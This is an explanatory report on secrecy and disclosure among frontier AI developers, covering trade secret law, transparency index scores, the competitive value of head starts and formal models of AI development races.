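# Secrecy in frontier AI development and the limits of public disclosure

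## What do frontier AI developers keep secret?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American examples. All four publish test scores and safety documents for their models, but they publish far less about how they train, run, secure and supply their systems.

To make a language model, a developer designs a neural network, gathers a very large amount of text and other data, and trains the network by having it repeatedly predict the next word and adjusting it after each error. These adjustments change the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers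 see only the models' answers. Other developers, many of them Chinese, let anyone download the weights, though these do not come with the data or methods used to produce them.

### Kinds of operational detail

Developers used to routinely disclose a model's architecture, which is the design of its network, and its size, which usually means the number of weights, also called parameters. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, noted in *Behold Mythos!* that Anthropic had disclosed neither for Claude Mythos 5, a model it offered to selected partners in 2026.

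Developers give training data a little more space, usually in the system card, the document published with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, nearly all of them about evaluations, and covers training data and process in less than one page. It describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It names Anthropic's web crawler but none of the datasets, and gives no quantities.

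An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes training or running models cheaper or better. Outsiders can rarely identify one, but they can see where an explanation is missing. In March 2023, a journalist asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, how the company had made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts. "We just teach it not to hallucinate," Sutskever answered, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Two colleagues added an outline that named the techniques but didn't give enough detail to repeat them: a larger model, more data, about six months of further training with human feedback, and practice conversations generated by GPT-4 itself.

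Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. OpenAI would not tell Kahn how many specialised chips GPT-4 had needed or what its carbon footprint was. The two figures are related because anyone who knows how much energy a training run used can make a fair guess at the hardware.

Developers may keep secret the details of the processors they order or help to design, and the prices, volumes, delivery dates and financing in their supply contracts. Public information about these is sparse and often second-hand. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which tries to reconstruct Anthropic's finances from outside, describes a reported financing of about $35 billion in which the chip company Broadcom would back part of the value of the senior debt. Augment found no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

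Developers partly disclose their security measures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights. One slows the flow of data out of sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes takes longer and attracts notice. Another requires a second employee to approve access. Anthropic cut part of its note on the second control and removed one appendix, citing public safety in both cases. But it did disclose that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack.

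Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, often before or without public release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used a "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Outsiders cannot count such models unless the developer mentions them.

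Developers also publish the results of internal safety tests selectively. Anthropic had one of its Claude models review its risk assessment in August 2026 and published the model's criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that the company had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. The review suggested that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

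### Who can receive the information

Developers can redact information from a document before publishing it. They can also disclose information confidentially to a regulator, evaluator or legislature.

Among outsiders, evaluators usually see the most undisclosed material. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, all the redacted text of a pilot risk report it wrote in 2025 and invited METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. To write *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR staff read five passages missing from the public version of the February 2026 report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR such access when they joined Anthropic in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to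 March 2026)*.

A regulator may receive material that investors and the press have not seen. In June Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Legislators can also ask companies questions, and doing so does not oblige them to keep the answers confidential. When Anthropic replied to a member of the US House of Representatives about incidents in its cybersecurity testing, the Office of Rep. Casar published parts of the reply in a follow-up letter, including the admission that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

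### What the law protects

A good part of what developers withhold falls under trade secret law. The US definition stands in section 1839 of title 18 of the United States Code (2021), under *Definitions*. It covers nearly any financial, business, scientific or technical information, in any form, so the work lies in the conditions. IPWatchdog's *Definition of a ‘Trade Secret’ Under the DTSA* (2016) breaks them into tests, which together with the statute come to this:

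- The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Until 2016, information could be a trade secret under the statute only if "the public" did not know it. Congress then replaced "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. A training method that every rival AI laboratory uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if most people have never heard of it.

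Trade secret law protects the owner against improper means, such as theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of confidence. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful, so a competitor who works out the same method on its own may use and publish it.

Publishing a method therefore permanently ends its trade secret protection, because competitors then know it and it no longer meets the first test. A developer can
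share the same method with an evaluator who has promised confidentiality and keep the protection, because the promise is itself one of the measures that keep the method secret, and an evaluator who broke it could be liable for misappropriation. This difference explains much of the preference for confidential disclosure, since it leaves a company free to publish later, while publication can't be undone.

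A patent instead requires the inventor to publish a description full enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. In return, the state grants an exclusive right for a limited term, generally twenty years from filing in the United States. During that term, even a rival who developed the invention independently needs permission to use it. Frontier developers do hold patents, but OpenAI pledged in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its own only defensively, so long as others do not act against it or its users. Its patents provide little exclusivity under this pledge because it will not sue first.

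Some of what developers keep secret, in the ordinary sense of the word, would not meet the legal tests for a trade secret. An embarrassing test result, for example, does not become valuable to competitors merely because it is embarrassing.

### From open publication to GPT-4

In the 2010s, leading AI companies published much of their best work. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. At its founding as a nonprofit, OpenAI (2015) promised that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

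The first well-known break from open publication came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI presented GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a piece of text for a page or more. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, saying that people might misuse the model to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether withholding the model was right but thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better. It objected in particular to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up.

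OpenAI then released progressively larger versions and watched for harm. The first version had been about 8 percent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and the one in May was roughly a quarter. Selected partners studied the full model in the meantime. DeepLearning.AI reported in *How to Share Dangerous AI* that by the time a version with 774 million parameters was out, the company knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI published the full weights in November. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

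OpenAI only delayed the release of GPT-2, but its secrecy about GPT-4, four years later, had no end date. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI declined to give further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. One chart in the report shows how well OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but it gives their compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can tell that the small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how much compute any of the models used.

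OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but withheld the kind of description it had published for GPT-2, which it had described in some detail while keeping the model from the public.

Since 2023 developers have published more about risk, but they have not gone back to explaining how they build their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Risk reports with marked redactions are newer than the frameworks, and laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure. Over the same period, developers' scores on an outside transparency index have fallen.

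The practice of withholding whole models has also returned. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity and still published a detailed system card.

### The reasons developers give

Developers defend secrecy on three grounds, the plainest of which is competition. Sutskever told Kahn that OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4 primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that the company did not want rivals to replicate the model quickly. Anthropic makes a narrower claim in a 2026 risk report, saying that it redacts commercially sensitive or proprietary information where it judges that the public benefit would not justify revealing it.

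Another reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. If a developer published a full description of its defences, people trying to get past them could read it too. The security programme in Anthropic's February report is meant to guard against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, and it mainly protects the model weights. Algorithmic secrets can also be stolen, and they are far smaller than the weights, which makes them easier to carry away.

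The remaining reason for secrecy is the worry that readers, whoever they are, could misuse dangerous knowledge. OpenAI gave this reason for withholding GPT-2, and it is the other reason Anthropic redacts its risk reports. In 2023, Sutskever saw this as mostly a future concern. He expected that limiting information about how models are made would become important for safety as the models grew more capable.

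Developers do not always distinguish between competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited both for its whole list of GPT-4 omissions, from the hardware to the dataset, and did not indicate which reason applied to which item.

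## How much do developers disclose?

Developers' scores have fallen on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an assessment by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. A foundation model is a large, general model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that can serve as the basis for many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, came out in December 2025. It scored 13 companies, which averaged just under 41 points out of 100. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

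### How the index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, compute and money. Thirty concern the model itself, including its architecture, its test results and how the company released it. The other 36 cover who uses the model after release, under what rules, and how the company watches for misuse. A company earns points for making information public, whatever the information shows, so reporting high carbon emissions earns the same point as reporting low ones.

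In spring 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model, answering every indicator, and seven did. The team chose another six for their importance and wrote those reports itself, using company websites, model documentation, papers and reports to regulators. The remaining companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply, so they have no score. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

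For the six reports the team wrote itself, it also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found public information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers reviewed everything it found. Most of the information it added concerned use and policies, where companies scatter information over many web pages.

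Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
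| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |

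IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and state that these did not affect the results. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing before it buys.

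Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their flagship models, but all three scored below average.

The scores are for the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, so they do not cover disclosures about the companies' 2026 models.

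### Where disclosure is weakest

Companies disclose least about what goes into their models. On average they earned 9 of the 34 points for this. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most 3 each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

Companies disclose the least about their training data. The index has five indicators for data properties, such as size, languages and topics. Companies earned an average of 15 percent of the points on these indicators, and eight of the 13 earned none. Only IBM named the sources it licenses data from, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

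The average for compute was 26 percent. Ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy used, carbon emitted or water consumed in training. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models had cost to build. IBM put the total for one small model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the main training run.

Companies also disclose little about how people use their models. None gave detailed figures on how much people use them, though Anthropic has published analyses of what people do with Claude, including one based on a million conversations.

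Test results are easier to find but hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only two of them also released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well from memory, so readers can't tell how much of a score reflects ability. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

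Companies generally disclosed little, but security was a partial exception. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing this much weakens security little, if at all. Average scores were highest for rules of use, release practices and measures that help customers use a model safely, all between 69 and 75 percent. Companies need most of these documents anyway, for their customers or their lawyers.

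### An example: training compute

One indicator covers the compute used in the final training run. To earn the point, a company must give the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The number needs only one significant digit, but it must cover every stage of training, and the company must explain how it measured or estimated the figure.

Only IBM and Writer earned this point. IBM calculated its figure from processor time. The *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists 832,102 hours for the final run at a measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour, or 5.66 × 10²³ operations in total. The scorers accepted this figure even though it is for Granite 3.0 8B and the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored.

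Writer used a common rule of thumb instead. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter (one the model uses at a given step) and each token, or fragment of text:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company enters 50 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens and gets 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same formula helps to explain why Google would not answer, since anyone who knows two of the three quantities can estimate the third. Google objected, in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, that a compute figure combined with the number of parameters and details of the architecture and data could give competitors an idea of its approach. That is a reasonable objection to publishing all of them, but Google disclosed neither its model's size nor the amount of data, so the compute figure alone would give only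 the product of the two. A small model trained on a lot of text can need as much compute as a large one trained on less. The figure would still give rivals a rough idea of how much Google had invested in the run.

Google named its chips, the TPU v5p, which it designed itself, and said it had used several groups of 8,960 chips. It did not say how many groups, so it did not earn the point for hardware either.

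Meta earned no point for compute, but it disclosed enough to estimate it. It reported that Llama 4's pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, took 7.38 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. Multiplying this by the operations per hour of IBM's chips gives about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate is rough because Meta's chips may have run faster or slower than IBM's.

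IBM and Writer, the two companies that earned the point, probably had less to lose by disclosing how much compute they used. The index team gave companies an example answer of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 40 times Writer's figure and almost 90 times IBM's. Wan and colleagues compared the companies' answers with outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute. IBM and Writer show that a company can publish the number and stay in business, but they don't show what a developer at the frontier would lose by publishing it.

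### Why the fall in the average overstates the change

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The nine companies scored in both years fell by 6 points on average, from about 55 to 49. Four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged less than 22 and lowered the 2025 figure by another 8 or 9 points. The remaining 3 points or so came from the absence of five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024.

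The 6-point fall is an average that includes large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven developers lost almost 15 on average. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost 6 or fewer.

The indicators also changed, and only 9 of the 100 stayed exactly the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. It deliberately made several harder to meet. Previously, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some indicators became easier, since the team now asks for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Because of these changes, a company could lose points while still disclosing everything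 it had before.

The score also depends on who writes the report. In 2025, reports by companies averaged 54 points, and reports by the index team averaged 25. Companies can use their reports to publish information that no outsider could have found. Companies that refuse to write one may also be more secretive to begin with. All nine companies that appear in both years wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Anthropic did discuss its draft scores with the index team at length.

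Participation also matters for the earlier rise from 37 to 58. In 2023 the team gathered all the information itself. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 percent of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024. This drop is itself a sign of declining openness, and it doesn't depend on the wording of the indicators.

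Some companies stopped disclosing information in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024, which is also direct evidence of growing secrecy. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10²³ operations, but gave neither figure for its next flagship. Meta described the behaviours it prohibited in Llama 2 in a technical report, but published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's case is less clear, because anyone could download its 2024 flagship but not its 2025 one.

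Meta and OpenAI therefore became more secretive about their flagship models, at least on some subjects, but the evidence does not show that the industry as a whole became 17 points more secretive in a year.

### What the scores leave out

The scorers judge whether an answer meets the criterion but do not audit the company to check whether it is true, so a company can earn points for answers that are hard to reconcile with each other. Writer earned the points for two such answers. It estimated that building its model had taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations including experiments, 25 times as many as the final run. It also reported spending about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development. If the $6 million is the cost of the final run, as Wan and colleagues take it to be, the experiments used 24 times as much compute as the final run but cost a quarter as much.

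A company can earn some of the points by explaining why it has no answer. Writer got one for saying it did not know the pay or working conditions of the people who had produced some of its data. IBM got one for explaining that a contract prevented it from disclosing what it paid a data supplier. The rule is defensible because these explanations tell outsiders where the information is held or what is blocking its release, but outsiders still don't learn how much the workers earned.

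Companies can also raise their scores by learning what kind of answer earns points on the index. In 2025 the team gave companies a model answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the same format. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI wrote that it had trained o3 on public data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers, but it scored zero for its methods of acquiring data. IBM earned that point with one sentence that followed the index's categories.

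Because every indicator counts equally, companies with similar totals can have disclosed very different things. Alibaba earned 75 percent of the points for information about its model and none for risks, while OpenAI earned none for information about its model and 60 percent for risks. Someone who wants to build on a model would learn more from Alibaba, and someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous would learn more from OpenAI. The nine-point difference between their totals is of little use to either reader. The team also scores only one released flagship model per company, so models that developers use only internally do not count.

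Confidential disclosure doesn't count either. A developer that stops publishing a test result and sends it to a regulator instead loses a point, although the regulator now knows more. This may be happening more often. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, reported on 13 providers in 2026 and remarked that disclosure is moving from public to private channels.

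Developers also lack some of the information that outsiders want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warned that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Publishing every test result would therefore not close this gap.

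## How does secrecy affect competition between developers?

The commercial argument for secrecy is that it gives a developer more time to profit from a new training method before its rivals can use it. Finding a method can take months of experiments, most of which fail, but a rival that reads a full description can skip nearly all of them. The developer therefore has to earn back its costs mainly while it alone has the method, when it can sell a better model than its rivals or run an equally good one for less.

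### What a head start is worth

The cost of publishing depends on two numbers:

cost of publishing = extra profit per month × months of lead lost

The figures in this example are invented. A developer spends $100 million to find a method that brings in an extra $20 million a month until a rival has it. If the developer keeps the method secret, rivals take nine months to work it out, and the developer earns $180 million, for a profit of $80 million. If it publishes at once, rivals still need three months to adapt the method and train a model, so the developer earns $60 million, for a loss of $40 million. A developer that expected to have to publish would have no commercial reason to do the research.

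Publishing costs the developer much less if rivals would soon have worked out the secret method themselves. If they would have done so in four months, publishing costs the developer one month of lead, or $20 million, and the research loses money either way.

This argument applies best to training methods, because a rival can follow a full description of them. A compute total is much less useful to a rival, who would still have to find the methods and pay for the chips. In the example above, publishing a figure that saved rivals a week of planning would cost the developer about $5 million. A surprisingly low figure would help rivals more, because they would know there was a cheaper way to train worth looking for.

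The argument that disclosure helps rivals hardly applies to most safety test results. Knowing that a model gives dangerous answers to one question in fifty doesn't help rivals build a better one. The result may drive customers away, but the developer then loses money because customers know more about its product, not because rivals have copied it. A few results do help rivals, for example by revealing that a particular technique made a model much more capable. Developers redact some test evidence for this reason.

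Developers also gain from publishing. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers like to build a reputation through their papers, so a company that lets them publish can recruit better people. A company can also profit from a published idea if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Compute is the obvious example for a frontier developer, since a method for training very large models is most useful to the few companies that can afford to train them.

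In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made its vetting of papers stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In the invented example, a six-month embargo would preserve the developer's lead for as long as full secrecy would. Rivals would need another three months after publication to copy the method, so they would have it after nine months either way. The embargo would still make the laboratory less attractive to researchers who want credit quickly.

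### How long leads last

Outsiders can measure how long other developers take to match a model's test scores. Most estimates of this lag compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The lag is not a direct measure of how long a method stayed secret, because outsiders rarely know when a developer found it.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the leading model from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag has grown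 slightly.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier tend to be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

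The four-month figure probably understates closed developers' lead. Developers of open-weight models can train them towards the questions in public tests, and the models tend to do worse when the questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Closed developers also use their models internally before releasing them, and do not always release the best. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026), so OpenAI had it for about seven months before any rival could study its answers.

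Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how long open-weight models took to match early closed models of each new kind. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues describe the catch-up time as halving with each generation, but they compare only three generations, and the drop from 8.5 months to six is only about 30 percent. They still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

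Rivals can often catch up without reading a description of the method. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Once a product is out, rivals know it can be built and can assign people to build their own. Researchers also talk to each other and change employers, and developers can train their models on the answers of a competitor's models.

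Knowing a method is not enough to catch up, however. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if either company learned a method on the day of a release, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend more on compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

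Secrecy about methods probably matters most between companies with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI would lose more if Google read its training methods than if a small laboratory did.

The monthly profit from a lead may also be falling for some kinds of work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and that most corporate work does not need the most capable model. OpenRouter is a skewed sample, because most Claude users don't go through it. Customers still pay a great deal for the best models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025.

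OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Closed developers stand to benefit if governments scrutinise these models more closely, as Axios notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer can no longer revoke access or update safeguards once others have the weights. That is true whether or not Anthropic profits from the argument, but it is a reason to protect weights, not to withhold a compute total or a test result.

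### Free-riding and public duties

Companies also cite trade secrecy when governments or courts ask them for information. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that trade secrecy was never meant as a general protection against disclosure. They give two main justifications for it: it deters wrongful taking, and it prevents free-riding, where competitors profit from an investment they did not help pay for. A state that requires disclosure is not wrongfully taking anything, so only the second justification applies, and it supports secrecy only where disclosure would keep the company from recovering its investment. Companies can often recover it without secrecy, for example by being first to market or by holding a patent.

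Secrecy can seriously harm people outside a company. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that courts too often refuse to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

Some of Cofone and Strandburg's argument fits frontier developers poorly because it concerns systems that make decisions about people, such as job applicants and borrowers. A lender may have little investment to protect because it can build its system cheaply from data it already holds, whereas a frontier developer spends huge sums on compute and research. Competitors also find it hard to study a lender's system, because its decisions are spread across many applicants, but anyone can buy access to a frontier model and examine its answers. Frontier developers therefore have a stronger case for protection from free-riding than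 lenders do.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that markets reward useful inventions only if buyers can judge their quality. A customer can see whether an AI model writes working code, but can't easily tell whether it would help someone build a weapon. If developers keep such risks secret, the market may reward them for making models more capable but give them little reason to make the models safer.

The usual reply is that forced disclosure weakens the incentive to invest, as it did for the developer that stood to lose $40 million. Bostrom traces this argument to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. He adds that a rule forcing every developer to publish could reduce research spending across the industry, but that one developer choosing to publish would be less likely to do so. Openness saves researchers from duplicating each other's work. Bostrom found no general answer to whether a rule favouring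 openness would speed up or slow down progress.

The reply that disclosure helps rivals is strongest against a rule that requires developers to publish training methods promptly. It is weak against a rule that requires them to publish safety test results, because rivals learn little from most of them. It is weaker still against confidential disclosure to a regulator, because rivals learn nothing unless the information leaks. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest staged disclosure, which could work much like DeepMind's embargo. The delay would be hard to set, because nobody knows in advance how long rivals would take to find a method on their own.

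### A model of the race

Secrecy between rivals may also affect how carefully they work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI works safely, so a team that wins with a caution of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

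Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much caution teams choose when none of them can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, and with caution capped at 1, the results are:

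- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability.

When the teams know nothing, they settle on the level of caution, s, at which the expected gain from a small reduction equals the expected loss. If a team reduces s by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/µ. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, so the expected loss is ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e).

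When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the most risk, because strong teams are likely to win anyway. When two teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on how close its rival is. With maximum enmity, the team that is behind would give up nearly all its caution to win, so the leader can be only as cautious as the size of its lead allows.

As an example, let µ be 2 and e be 1. The table gives the probability of disaster for two pairs of teams, A and B, and the average over all possible pairs.

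| Capabilities | Neither team knows any | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.8, B 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| A 1.2, B 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

If Team A is far ahead and both teams know it, A can be fully cautious. If A is only slightly ahead and both know it, A cuts its caution to 0.2. On average, the danger of finding out that the race is close outweighs the benefit of finding out that it is not.

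Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that danger rises the more teams know about capabilities, but their formulas give a more mixed result. When cutting corners matters more than skill and the teams are less hostile (µ and e are both 0.5), the average risk is 50 percent if neither team knows anything, 78 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 67 percent if both know both. In that case, publishing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private. Total ignorance is never worse than the other conditions under these formulas, but it is unrealistic for developers that test their own models. Developers today are somewhere between the other two conditions, because they publish test scores for released models but often not for internal ones.

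### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar race between two states. The probability that the state with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the state ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

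For one set of values, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when m is below about 6, the race is safer if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Above that level, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Luck plays a larger part when m is low, so a state gains little by cutting corners, even if it knows that its rival is close. If it learns that it is far behind, it has less reason to take risks.

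Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate public information might have prevented some of this build-up, but it can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, the Americans learned that they were slightly behind and hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

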